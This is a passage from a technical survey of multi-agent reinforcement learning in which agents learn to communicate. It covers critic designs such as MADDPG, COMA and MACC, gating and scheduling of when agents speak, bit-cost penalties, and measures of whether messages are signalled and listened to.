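DDPG's agents scored their 32% by chance, without learning any part of a code. The speaker sent the same symbol every time, and the listener ignored it and went to the middle of the landmarks, from which it sometimes ended up on the right one. The middle is a reasonable place for a listener that knows nothing about the target, since it is never very far from any landmark. However, a listener that always goes there gives the speaker no reason to prefer one symbol to another. MADDPG's 84% understates how well its agents learned the task, because listeners that had learned it sometimes hovered just outside the target.

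Lowe and colleagues suspect that the other algorithms fail because the speaker gets inconsistent feedback. A speaker that sends the right symbol is still penalised if the listener goes the wrong way. In support, they report that ordinary policy-gradient methods do learn when the listener only has to name what the speaker saw, in a single step, or when the agents and landmarks always start in the same, evenly spread positions.

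Lowe and colleagues illustrate the problem with N agents that each choose 0 or 1 at random and get a reward only if they all choose 1. A single try moves the policies in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, which is 1 in 4 for two agents and 1 in 1,024 for ten. They argue that a central critic makes the feedback less variable because it takes the other agents' actions into account. They add that the environment no longer seems to keep changing, because the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, whatever policies produced that action.

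This last argument applies only partly to messages. The joint action determines which symbol the listener will receive, but the symbol's value also depends on how the listener will respond to it. That response changes as the listener learns, so the critic has to keep revising its estimates.

### Credit for one agent's choice

Even an accurate Q-value does not show how much the speaker contributed. If the listener is already next to the target, the Q-value is high whichever symbol the speaker sends. To judge the symbol, the algorithm has to compare it with the other symbols the speaker could have sent in the same situation.

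Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, built this comparison into an algorithm called COMA. It has one central critic for the whole team and gives agent i the advantage

Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(uᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, uᵢ′)),

where the sum runs over every action uᵢ′ that agent i could have taken, and u₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay fixed. The sum is called the counterfactual baseline. It is the return the team could expect if agent i chose again at random from its own policy while everyone else did the same as before.

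COMA builds on difference rewards, an older method that compares the team's reward with what it would have been had one agent taken a default action. That usually requires an extra simulation for each agent, and someone has to choose the default. COMA instead uses the critic to make the comparison. Its baseline is the average of the critic's values for the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. Subtracting this baseline does not change the expected gradient, because the baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes.

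The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns a Q-value for each of agent i's actions. With four agents and five moves each, it has 5 outputs per agent instead of 625 for all joint actions. One pass through the network gives all the Q-values needed to compute the baseline.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on combat in StarCraft, where the agents had no message channel. Messages are difficult for COMA because it keeps the other agents' actions fixed, and a message works only by changing them. If the listener receives the symbol and responds within the same step, fixing its move makes every symbol look equally good. If the symbol arrives one step later, its effect is part of the future return, so COMA can in principle give credit for it. But the critic has to learn each symbol's value from experience while the listener's responses are still changing.

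### Calculating a message's value from the listener's policy

Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, avoid this by not learning message values at all. Their method, MACC, trains a central critic to estimate only the value of environment actions, Q(s, u). It then calculates the value of a message m from the critic and the listener's current policy:

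Q_c(m) = Σ π(u′ | o′, m) Q(s′, u′).

The sum is over the moves u′ the listener could make at the next step, when the state is s′ and the listener sees o′ and receives m. Each move's value is weighted by the probability that the listener makes it. As in COMA, a message's advantage is its value minus the average value of the messages the speaker might have sent.

Suppose going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. The listener goes left with probability 0.8 after message A and 0.3 after message B, and the speaker sends each message half the time. The values and advantages are:

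- message A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- message B: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3
- the speaker's average: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55
- the advantages: 0.8 − 0.55 = +0.25 for A and 0.3 − 0.55 = −0.25 for B

Training makes message A more likely in this situation. If the listener changes and goes left with probability 0.4 after A, the calculated value of A immediately drops to 0.4. A critic that learned message values from experience would need new episodes to update its estimate.

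If the listener ignores messages, it goes left equally often after A and B. Both messages then have the same value, both advantages are zero and the speaker learns nothing. MACC therefore has an optional extra goal for the listener, which Vanneste and colleagues call the social loss:

Lˢ = −(λ/k) Σ |π(u | o, m) − π(u | o, m with bit x flipped)|.

The sum runs over the k bits of the message, and λ sets the goal's weight. Training lowers the loss, so the listener learns to change its behaviour when a bit changes. The goal rewards any reaction, useful or not, as does the listener's goal in Eccles and colleagues' work.

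The formula above covers messages that a listener acts on directly. A message may also matter by leading another agent to send a different one. MACC adds a second term for this effect and calculates it backwards from the end of the episode, because the message's value depends on the value of the messages that follow. The exact calculation goes through all the listeners' joint actions, which takes a lot of computation when there are many listeners. A faster version goes through every action of one listener at a time and samples the actions of the others, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

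Vanneste and colleagues compared MACC with COMA and MADDPG on speaker-listener and three related tasks. In the second task, Simple Reference, each of two agents knows the other's target. The third has one speaker and three listeners, and in the fourth, the speaker's messages reach the listener only through a broker. The table shows the average reward near the end of training; higher is better.

| Task | MACC | MACC without social loss | COMA | MADDPG |
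|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-listener | −14.10 | −13.95 | −28.17 | −25.19 |
| Simple Reference | −14.56 | −14.39 | −56.03 | −37.80 |
| One speaker, three listeners | −14.01 | −21.18 | −30.51 | −37.62 |
| Speaker-listener with a broker | −23.94 | −33.74 | −33.79 | −34.21 |

MACC did best on every task. The social loss made little difference to the final reward in the first two tasks, though agents took longer to learn without it. It made a much bigger difference in the tasks with three listeners or a broker. In another game, six agents had to find out whether they had all received the same number. MACC scored 0.98 out of 1 with the social loss and 0.74 without it.

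COMA and MADDPG learned a basic code faster than MACC in the speaker-listener task, but then stopped improving. Vanneste and colleagues explain MACC's slower start by noting that its message values are of little use until the listener has begun to respond to messages.

These averages cover only three runs each, because Vanneste and colleagues ran each method five times and left out the best and worst runs. Part of MACC's lead over COMA may also come from its separate policies for moves and messages rather than from how it values messages. In Simple Reference, COMA had to choose among 20 combinations of move and message.

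### Old messages in stored experience

MADDPG learns from a store of past steps, which held up to a million in Lowe and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the speaker used symbol 2 for red early in training and now uses it for blue. An early step pairs symbol 2 with a red target, so training on it teaches the listener to go to red after symbol 2, which is now wrong.

The central critic does not solve this problem. Its input shows that the target in the stored step was red, so it can correctly give a high value to a move towards red. But the listener's policy receives only the symbol, so the move it learns to make after symbol 2 depends on which targets are stored with symbol 2.

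RIAL did not use stored experience for this reason, but that wastes data. Ahilan and Dayan keep the old steps and update their messages. For each stored step, their algorithm gives the speaker's old observation to the speaker's current policy and replaces the symbol the listener received with the one the speaker would send now. The early step with the red target then carries the symbol the speaker currently uses for red.

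This works because a message has no direct effect on the world, so the target and the positions in the stored step remain correct when the symbol changes. Replacing an old move is harder, because a different move would have led to different positions. When the algorithm trains the speaker, it keeps the speaker's original symbol, because that is the action whose value the critic has to learn.

Ahilan and Dayan tested the correction on speaker-listener with five landmarks instead of three, running each method 20 times. Ordinary MADDPG earned about as much reward as a pair that reliably reaches only four of the five landmarks. With the correction, agents reached all five more often. Many runs stayed at the four-landmark level for a while and then improved suddenly. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that the speaker occasionally finds a better symbol for the fifth landmark, and that the correction lets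 the listener adapt before the speaker drops it. Giving the critic the training iteration number, an earlier remedy for outdated experience, did not help.

In a harder task, three speakers form a chain, and each knows a different colour that is not the target. The last speaker has to tell the listener which of four landmarks to go to. Each message depends on the one before it, so the algorithm has to replace the messages in order, starting with the first speaker. Agents trained this way learned much faster and did better than agents trained with MADDPG alone. Correcting only one step of the chain brought no clear improvement.

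The experiments used agents without memory and channels without loops. Ahilan and Dayan point out a further problem for agents that announce their next move. A new message might name one move while the stored step still contains another, so the listener would learn from a false announcement that the speaker never made.

### Why a central critic can make learning noisier

The results so far suggest that a critic with more information gives agents better feedback. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is not true in general. They compare a central critic, Q(h, a), which takes all agents' histories and actions as input, with a local critic, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which takes only those of agent i. If both are accurate,

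Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ].

The local value is the average of the central values over everything agent i cannot see. Agent i's policy cannot respond to what it does not see, so its updates average over the same unseen information. The expected gradient is therefore the same with either critic.

For example, in the Climb Game, two agents choose actions at the same time and share the reward in the corresponding cell of a payoff table.

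| | Agent 1 chooses 1 | Agent 1 chooses 2 | Agent 1 chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 chooses 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 chooses 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 chooses 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents do best if both choose option 1. But if agent 2 chooses at random, option 1 earns agent 1 an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, while option 3 earns 3.7. A central critic can learn that a reward of 11 is available, but this doesn't help, because the updates for option 1 use 11, −30 and 0 about equally often and still average −6.3. In experiments with 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on option 3 and a reward of 5.

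A speaker can be in the same position. If the listener has not yet learned to respond to the right symbol, sending that symbol does not raise the average reward, and an accurate central critic leaves that average unchanged.

The central critic can also make individual updates more variable. In Lyu and colleagues' Morning Game, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic assigns cereal a value of 1.5 every time. A central critic assigns it 3 if the second agent chose milk and 0 if it chose vodka. The average is the same, but the variance is 2.25 instead of 0. Differences in what the other agents have observed add variance in the same way.

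This contradicts Lowe and colleagues' argument that knowing the other agents' actions makes the feedback less variable. It also shows an advantage of MACC's calculation, which averages over the listener's policy. In the left-right example, a critic that rated the listener's actual move after message A would return 1 or 0, while MACC gets 0.8 every time.

MADDPG's large advantage over DDPG in the speaker-listener task is compatible with the proofs, which assume that both critics are already accurate. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A local critic is usually harder to train because its targets depend on information it doesn't receive. In the Morning Game, cereal earns 3 on some occasions and 0 on others, and a local critic has to average them, while a central critic quickly learns the value of each combination. A local critic that learns from stored steps also averages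 over moves that its partners would no longer make. MADDPG's critic takes those moves as input, so they are less likely to distort its estimates. The proofs also concern updates that multiply a Q-value by the gradient of an action's log-probability, as COMA does, whereas MADDPG follows the gradient of the critic itself. The central critic's advantage seems to come from being easier to train, and it may disappear on other tasks.

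Lyu and colleagues found that central and local critics usually performed about equally well. In several navigation tasks, agents with local critics learned more reliably. In a task where agents must catch a moving target together, central critics fell further behind local ones as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, which gave the agents more possible observations.

### Critics that see only the state

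Many central critics take the true state of the world as input instead of the agents' histories. The state is compact and, in a simulator, easy to get. But Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a critic can be biased, so that it pushes the policies in the wrong direction even on average. Agents in the same state may know different things about it and therefore behave differently, but a critic that receives only the state has to give all these cases the same value.

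Lyu and colleagues use the example of Dec-Tiger, in which two agents stand before two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Listening gives the team a reward of −2, and each agent hears which side the tiger is on with 85% accuracy. Opening the correct door together gives a reward of 20. Suppose the agents' policy is to listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. When both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are almost certain where it is, and the expected return from opening the right-hand door is 19.93. Lyu and colleagues also put the value of listening once more after this history at 19.93, whereas a state-only critic would put it at −18.175. The state-only critic would give the same value before the agents had heard anything, so its value does not reflect what they have learned.

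The same problem can arise with messages. Suppose a listener with memory receives a message that the target is red and acts on it several steps later. Until then, the world looks the same as if the message had never arrived, so a critic given only the world's state cannot distinguish the two cases and may give the speaker too little credit. This is less of a problem for MADDPG's critic in the speaker-listener task, because its input includes the listener's observation, which contains the latest symbol.

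Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories. This removes the bias, although in theory it leads to the noisiest updates of the critics they compare. In practice these critics often did best, because the state makes it easier to learn accurate values. On many standard tasks the choice of critic made little difference, which Lyu and colleagues attribute partly to agents already being able to see most of what matters. Such tasks are a poor guide to communication, which is useful when agents cannot see what matters.

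### Mixed and local critics in 2026

Recent work tries to keep the benefits of central information while relying on it less. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, use one critic in two ways. At every step it estimates each agent's advantage once from the full state and once from only the part of the state that the agent can see. If the two advantages have the same sign, the policy learns from the local one. If one is positive and the other negative, the algorithm mixes them:

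A = χA_G + (1 − χ)A_L, with χ = tanh([−A_G A_L]₊ / M).

A_G is the advantage from the full state and A_L is the local advantage. The brackets turn negative numbers into 0, and M measures how much the product A_G A_L typically varies in the batch. For example, if A_G = −2, A_L = 1 and M = 2, then χ = tanh(1) = 0.76 and the mixed advantage is −1.28, which has the same sign as A_G. If A_G were +2, the policy would use the local advantage of 1.

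TANDEM had the highest average reward in eight of nine set-ups, which involved finding targets, collecting samples and fighting fires. On a small target-finding map, it scored 3.70, against 2.63 for MAPPO, the next best method. It is less clear that mixing the local and full-state advantages is responsible. When Saleh Abadi and colleagues used only the local advantage, performance fell significantly in just one set-up, a firefighting task in which fires and available firefighters change during an episode. On a larger target-finding map, using only the full-state advantage scored 9.10, against TANDEM's 6.91. TANDEM also beat MAPPO in set-ups where the two advantages were identical, so some of its lead must come from something else, such as its attention-based critic. The study trained each method with a single random seed, and none of its three tasks centres on messages.

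*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the input to MADDPG's critic grows with every agent added to the team. Its variant, MADDPG-K, gives each critic only the observations and actions of its own agent and that agent's k nearest neighbours. With k = 2, the input covers three agents whether the team has three members or nine. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, MADDPG-K matched MADDPG with three agents and matched or beat it with up to nine. Its lead was largest with five agents and then shrank. Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect that MADDPG would overtake MADDPG-K in large enough teams, because its critics would lack too much information.

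Jensen and Goppelsroeder did not test a task that depends on messages, and distance may be a poor way to choose a speaker's critic inputs. Agents that are far apart often have the most to tell each other, since they observe different things. If the listener is not among the speaker's nearest neighbours, the critic's inputs leave out the move that the message was meant to influence. The paper notes that other measures of closeness are possible. For a speaker, a natural choice would be to include the agents that receive its messages.

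### What a message's value reveals about its meaning

A critic's value for a message is an estimate of the reward that will follow, which depends on the situation and the listener as well as the message. In the left-right example, message A has an advantage of +0.25 when left is the better direction. If right is worth 1 and left 0, the same calculation gives A an advantage of −0.25. The listener responds to A in the same way in both cases, so A's meaning to the listener has not changed.

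Messages with different meanings can also have the same value. For example, the expected return may be the same whether a speaker correctly sends the symbol for red or the symbol for blue.

An advantage of zero can mean that the listener ignores the message, that it responds but all its possible moves are equally good, or that the speaker always sends this message. Suppose the speaker in the example comes to send A 90% of the time. The average value of its messages is now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, so A's advantage is +0.05 and B's is −0.45. If the speaker always sends A, A's advantage is zero, although sending B would still lower the expected return by 0.5. Comparing the Q-values of A and B directly is a better way to find out whether the choice of message matters. Some systems use such comparisons to decide whether an agent should speak at all.

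Comparing the critic's values across many situations can show which symbol suits which colour with the current listener. For example, symbol 1 may have the highest value whenever the target is red, and symbol 2 whenever it is blue. The values do not show which symbol the speaker actually sends, or whether the listener takes symbol 1 to mean "red", "the first landmark" or "go left". The term π(u′ | o′, m) in MACC's formula, which is the probability of each move after each message, is a more direct clue because it describes only the listener's response, whereas the value combines that response with the reward.

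The estimates may also be wrong, particularly for messages the speaker rarely sends, because the critic was trained on few examples of them. A high value is therefore a reason to replace the message in a real episode and check whether the listener behaves differently.

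## Deciding when to speak, to whom and how much

In most of the systems described so far, every agent sends a message at every step. Suppose ten agents each send 32 numbers, at the usual 32 bits per number, over separate links to the other nine. The team then sends 92,160 bits per step. If each agent speaks at only one step in four, the average falls to 23,040 bits. Sending to three agents instead of nine would alone reduce the original total to 30,720, and using 4 bits per number would alone reduce it to 11,520. The savings multiply, so combining all three reduces the average to 960 bits per step.

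Agents can separately limit how often they send messages, how many recipients they send them to and how long the messages are, and the benefit of each limit depends on the channel. A radio broadcast reaches every agent in range, so choosing fewer recipients doesn't reduce traffic, although it leaves each listener with less to process. The measure of communication in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) adds up the bits of every message an agent sends, but does not count recipients.

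Chen and colleagues classify designs by "five Ws": who communicates with whom, what they communicate, when and why. Sending messages less often is a choice about when, sending them to fewer agents is a choice about whom, and shortening them is a choice about what. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025) uses a coarser division between topology (who is connected to whom, and when) and message content. Zhang, Yu and Zhong complain that evaluations often report success rates but overlook the communication needed to achieve them.

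### A gate trained by reward

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added an on-off gate to CommNet, in which each agent receives the average of the others' hidden states. In their model, IC3Net, a small network reads agent k's hidden state xₖ and sets a gate gₖ to 1 (send) or 0 (stay silent) for the next step. Agent j then receives

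cⱼ = W · Σ gₖxₖ / (J − 1),

where the sum runs over all the other agents, J is the number of agents present and W is a learned matrix. REINFORCE, the trial-and-error method described earlier, trains the gate.

The gate can only make agents speak less often, and in cooperative tasks it hardly did. Predators hunting for a stationary prey kept their gates open almost all the time when they earned more if others also reached it. For the junction task, Singh and colleagues fixed every gate at 1 (open), so the gate cannot explain why IC3Net succeeded 89% of the time on the medium version and CommNet 54%. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to giving each agent its own reward. When predators competed for the prey, they learned to stay quiet, especially once they had reached it.

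This is to be expected if sending messages carries no penalty, because a team with a shared reward then has little reason to close a gate. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticizes the gate on different grounds, calling it a black box that is trained only through reward and has no explicit measure of uncertainty or of disagreement between agents' beliefs. It proposes basing the decision to communicate on how far those beliefs differ.

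### Gates and schedules trained by a critic

A critic can give a gate more specific feedback by estimating what communication adds. In ATOC, which Jiang and Lu (2018) introduced in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, an "attention unit" estimates from an agent's hidden state whether it should start a conversation. If so, the agent forms a group with a limited number of nearby agents, which lasts for 15 steps in the experiments. The critic supplies the training signal,

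ΔQ = average over the group of [Q(o, a) − Q(o, ā)],

where a is the action an agent takes after communicating and ā is the one it would have taken alone. The critic here sees only one agent's observation and action.

At the end of each episode, the algorithm rescales these differences so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest 0, and trains the attention unit to predict the rescaled values. Because these targets are relative, the step where communication helped least gets a target of 0 even if communication helped at every step.

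*Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) deals with wireless channels on which only a few agents can transmit at once. In its system, SchedNet, each agent computes a weight from its own observation, and the k agents with the highest weights broadcast. A central critic estimates the return for each combination of weights, and the networks that compute the weights are trained using the critic's gradient, as the actors are in MADDPG.

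In one test of SchedNet, four predators had to find a moving prey, and only one could speak per step, which cut transmissions by 75%. One predator had a wider view than the others, and in a 25-step example it spoke 14 times, while the others spoke 3, 4 and 4 times. SchedNet performed 43% better than a version in which agents took turns speaking, and 32% better in a second task, although teams with unrestricted communication did best.

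Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, object that SchedNet needs every agent's observations. In SchedNet, which Kim and colleagues designed, only the critic receives all the observations, but the agents still have to find out whose weight is highest. Kim and colleagues propose that agents do this using the rules by which Wi-Fi devices compete for a channel.

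In Ding and colleagues' system, I2C, the listener chooses whom to hear from. It sends a short request to an agent it can see, which replies with an encoding of its observation. A "prior network" selects which agent to ask, and learns from a central critic how much each agent's action should affect the other's choice of action.

Suppose agents A and B should go to different landmarks, one on the left and one on the right. The critic gives a value of 2 if they separate and 0 if they don't. If B goes left, converting these values into probabilities with a softmax gives A a 0.88 probability of going right. If the calculation ignores B's choice, each direction has a probability of 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second, is 0.33. If B's choice did not matter to A, the divergence would be 0. The prior network learns to predict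 whether the divergence exceeds a threshold, using only A's observation and B's identity.

With seven agents and seven landmarks, I2C agents occupied 6.1 landmarks on average. Agents that always communicated with everyone in view occupied 4.7, and agents that communicated about as much as I2C but chose partners at random occupied 4.8. Choosing the right partners therefore mattered more than the amount of communication. The share of visible agents that I2C agents contacted rose above 80% early in an episode, when they had to agree on targets, and fell to about 10% by the end.

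### Attention by listeners

Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, let listeners weight the messages they receive. Each message has a signature kᵢ, which indicates whom it is relevant to, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content. Listener j computes a query qⱼ from its hidden state, and then

αⱼᵢ = softmax over i of (qⱼ · kᵢ / √d), and cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢvᵢ,

where d is the length of the signature. The weights αⱼᵢ add up to 1, and the listener's policy receives the weighted sum cⱼ. No one labels which messages are relevant; the task reward trains the weights along with the rest of the network.

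In TarMAC, every agent broadcasts its whole message at every step, although the method is often described as targeted communication. The signature makes messages longer, taking up 16 of their 48 numbers in the experiments. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that calculating a score for every pair of agents takes substantial computation in both training and use.

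To reduce communication, Ding and colleagues added an I2C gate to TarMAC. This time the critic measured the effect of the received messages themselves. In the junction task, communication fell by about 34% on the medium version and 37% on the hard one, while success rates went from 97.6% to 97.9% on medium and from 89.2% to 92.2% on hard.

### A price on bits

As Kapoor and colleagues point out, gates control how often agents speak but not how precisely. Their system extends differentiable discrete communication learning (DDCL), the method described earlier in which speaker and listener share random numbers so that gradients can pass through rounded signals. It gives short codes to whole numbers near zero and longer codes to larger ones. The actual code length changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth estimate of it. For each number z in a message, the cost is

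log₂(2|z|/δ + 1),

where δ is the distance between rounding levels. A signal of 0 costs nothing, one of 3.5δ costs 3 bits and one of 7.5δ costs 4. The algorithm adds up these costs over all numbers, links and steps, multiplies the total by a price λ and adds it to the quantity that training minimises. The speaker then has a reason to use large signals only when they improve the listener's actions enough.

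In a test on an 8 × 8 grid, a speaker told a listener which of six goals to reach. The speaker used 0.25 bits on average for the most common goal, which came up 51.5% of the time, and about 16 bits for the rarest, which came up 0.3% of the time. The listener always succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues compare the learned code with a fixed 6-bit code for all 64 squares, but only six squares served as goals, and 3 bits are enough to tell them apart. Although the learned code was efficient for the most common goal, it averaged 4.75 bits overall, against a theoretical minimum of 1.81. When the penalty on communication was increased further, the messages shrank to a few bits per episode and the success rate fell to 55%.

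Kapoor and colleagues also added DDCL to IC3Net, TarMAC, a plain Transformer, and two systems that learn which agents to connect (GA-Comm and MAGIC). The table compares some of the results with those of versions that use 32 bits per number. Changes in success are relative, with 95% confidence intervals from five runs.

| System and task | Reduction in bits | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
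| IC3Net, hard junction | 37-fold | +6.0% (0.1 to 13.4) |
| TarMAC, hard junction | 12-fold | −5.8% (−10.7 to −0.6) |
| Transformer, hard junction | about 180,000-fold | 0.0% (−0.2 to 0.2) |
| MAGIC, hard predator-prey | 10-fold | +13.8% (−7.5 to 47.8) |
| Transformer, hard predator-prey | 7,600-fold | −9.7% (−11.7 to −8.4) |

The savings are large and consistent, but the effects on success vary. The biggest reported gain, 467% for IC3Net in a football simulation, lies outside its confidence interval of 12% to 428%, so it is hard to interpret.

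The 32-bit baseline is also wasteful. In the hard predator-prey task, MAGIC with DDCL saved no bits compared with a fixed 4-bit code, but its success rate was 156% higher. In the hard junction task, TarMAC with DDCL used about an eighth as many bits as the 4-bit version, but its success rate was 7% lower.

Shortening 32-bit numbers cannot by itself produce a 180,000-fold reduction, so the Transformer's cars must have sent almost nothing. They may hardly have needed messages, since Kapoor and colleagues' cars observe a local area, and Ding and colleagues found that communication in this task becomes trivial if cars can see even one square around them. The cars may instead have learned to get information from the absence of a message.

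### Do gates and weights show what matters?

Gates and attention weights are easy to log and can be read without decoding any message, because a gate is a single bit and an attention weight is one number per pair of agents. Das and colleagues argue that these weights let people inspect which agent is communicating what, and to whom. In one example, an agent looking for a blue square gives a high weight to a teammate that is passing over blue, and the searching agent later reaches that spot. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination through Connectivity-driven Communication* (Pesce and Montana, 2020) also presents its learned connection weights as interpretable patterns.

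Such patterns show which messages were weighted most heavily, but a heavily weighted message may not change what the listener does. A car about to brake for an obstacle will brake whatever the message. A message's contribution also depends on its value as well as its weight. A weight of 0.8 on a value of 0.1 adds 0.08 to the listener's input, while a weight of 0.2 on a value of 2 adds 0.4. Because the weights must add up to 1, some will be high even when no message is useful.

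Gates and schedules are also limited as evidence of which messages matter. IC3Net's gates may be open only because agents weren't penalized for speaking. SchedNet always picks k speakers, even if none of them has anything important to report. ATOC and I2C provide better evidence because they learn from estimates of what communication changes, but those estimates can be wrong.

An attention map can show where agents communicate, but not how much they depend on it. Jiang and Lu's map of 50 agents shows communication concentrated where agents are crowded and landmarks are still free, which seems sensible. They also tested trained teams with the channel switched off. In the landmark task, the share of occupied landmarks fell from 92% to 40%. In a task where agents push a heavy ball, the reward fell only from 0.95 to 0.86, while agents trained without communication scored 0.50. In the second task,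 communication seems to have helped mainly during training.

### When silence is a message

Suppose a speaker at a junction can see a crossing road that an approaching car cannot. It sends a warning when another vehicle is coming and stays quiet when the path is clear. If the path is clear 90% of the time, the speaker will look mostly inactive in a log of messages, even though the car uses its silence to decide to drive on.

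In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. A warning, with probability 0.1, carries 3.32 bits, and silence, with probability 0.9, carries 0.15. Because silence is nine times as common, it contributes 0.14 of the average 0.47 bits per step, or 29% of the information.

A neural network can learn to respond to silence because it still receives an input. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces a missing message with zeros in CommNet and TarMAC. In TarMAC, a signature of zeros gives a score of 0, which the softmax turns into a positive weight. If two speakers have scores of 1 and −1 and a third agent is silent, the speakers get weights of 0.67 and 0.09, and the silent agent gets 0.24, more than the second speaker.

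Kapoor and colleagues' speaker probably relies on silence too. Its messages for the most common goal average 0.25 bits, which suggests that it usually sends nothing and that the listener goes to that goal by default.

A log therefore has to include what each agent observed when it stayed quiet. Even then, the log cannot show whether the car relies on the silence or would have driven on anyway. To find out, a researcher can send a warning when the path is clear, or block a warning when the path is not clear, and see whether the car behaves differently.

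## How to tell whether agents are communicating at all

Agents communicate only if the speaker's symbols depend on what it observes and the listener responds to them. A speaker's symbols can match its observations perfectly while the listener ignores them, and a listener can react strongly to symbols that the speaker picks at random. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call the speaker's part positive signalling and the listener's part positive listening. They found that some common measures detect only positive signalling, so agents can score well on them without communicating.

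### Signalling and listening

An agent shows positive signalling if its messages over an episode depend statistically on its observations or its environment actions. In other words, someone who knows the messages can predict the observations or actions better than someone who doesn't. An agent shows positive listening if there is some message m from another agent for which

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0.

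Here π is the listener's policy, o is its observation and 0 is a message of all zeros. The bars stand for the distance between the resulting behaviour in the two cases, measured over all the steps that follow, not just the next one.

In the one-choice landmark task, the speaker has 27 possible rules for turning three colours into three symbols. Three rules use the same symbol for every colour, and the other 24 all count as positive signalling. An untrained speaker may already follow one of these 24, which counts as positive signalling even if the listener always picks the first landmark.

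Listening can occur without signalling. Suppose the speaker picks symbols at random, and the listener goes to the first landmark after symbol 1, the second after symbol 2 and the third after symbol 3. The listener's choice depends entirely on the messages, but the pair's average reward is 1/3, the same as if the listener guessed.

Lowe and colleagues call their definitions of positive signalling and positive listening very loose, since most agents with a channel will satisfy both to some degree. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) also calls positive listening a relatively weak demand. The practical question is how much the agents signal and listen.

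### Measures and what they miss

The most common test is to train one team with a channel and another without, and compare their rewards. A clear gain is good evidence that the messages carry something useful. Reward is less helpful for comparing two algorithms, because the agents that earn more may just have learned to move better. The lack of a gain doesn't prove that agents ignore each other's messages, since a team without a channel may do equally well by learning a fixed convention.

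Adding a communication channel can make a team perform worse. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) trained four predators to find a prey on a 10 × 10 grid, with a simulated wireless channel that loses messages. Predators without communication took 25.0 steps, while those with TarMAC's messages and the same training method took 43.0, plausibly because the unreliable channel made learning harder.

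Other measures look at the messages themselves. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

Here p(a, m) is the share of test episodes in which the agent sends m and then does a, p(a) is the share in which it does a, and p(m) is the share in which it sends m. The result is 0 if the message gives no information about the action. If the agent takes two actions equally often and sends a different symbol before each, the result is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The speaker in the speaker-listener task never moves, so a researcher would have to replace the action in the formula with the target's colour.

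Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula as speaker consistency, but with the listener's next action instead of the speaker's. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced both measures, with speaker consistency rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Both rely on counting what happens to occur together. The causal influence of communication, which Lowe and colleagues propose, relies on an intervention. For each test situation, the researcher holds the listener's observation o fixed, feeds its policy each possible message in turn and records the probability of each action. The influence in that situation is

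CIC = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ π(a | o, m) log [π(a | o, m) / p(a | o)], with p(a | o) = Σₘ p(m) π(a | o, m),

and the final figure is the average over many situations. The formula compares the listener's response to each message with its average response. In the earlier left-right example, the listener goes left with probability 0.8 after message A and 0.3 after message B, and the speaker sends each half the time. The average response is 0.55, and the causal influence is 0.13. It would be 0 if the listener ignored the messages and 0.69 if they fully determined its choice.

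The toy game with two digits shows how these measures can disagree. The speaker sees a digit, 0 or 1, and sends one bit. The listener also sees a digit and chooses action 1 or 2. The table gives the scores for four pairs of agents. The third column uses the speaker's digit in place of an action, and the last column weights both messages equally.

| Speaker | Listener | Message and speaker's digit | Instantaneous coordination | Causal influence |
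|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends its digit | Always chooses 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends a random bit | Chooses 1 after a 0 and 2 after a 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
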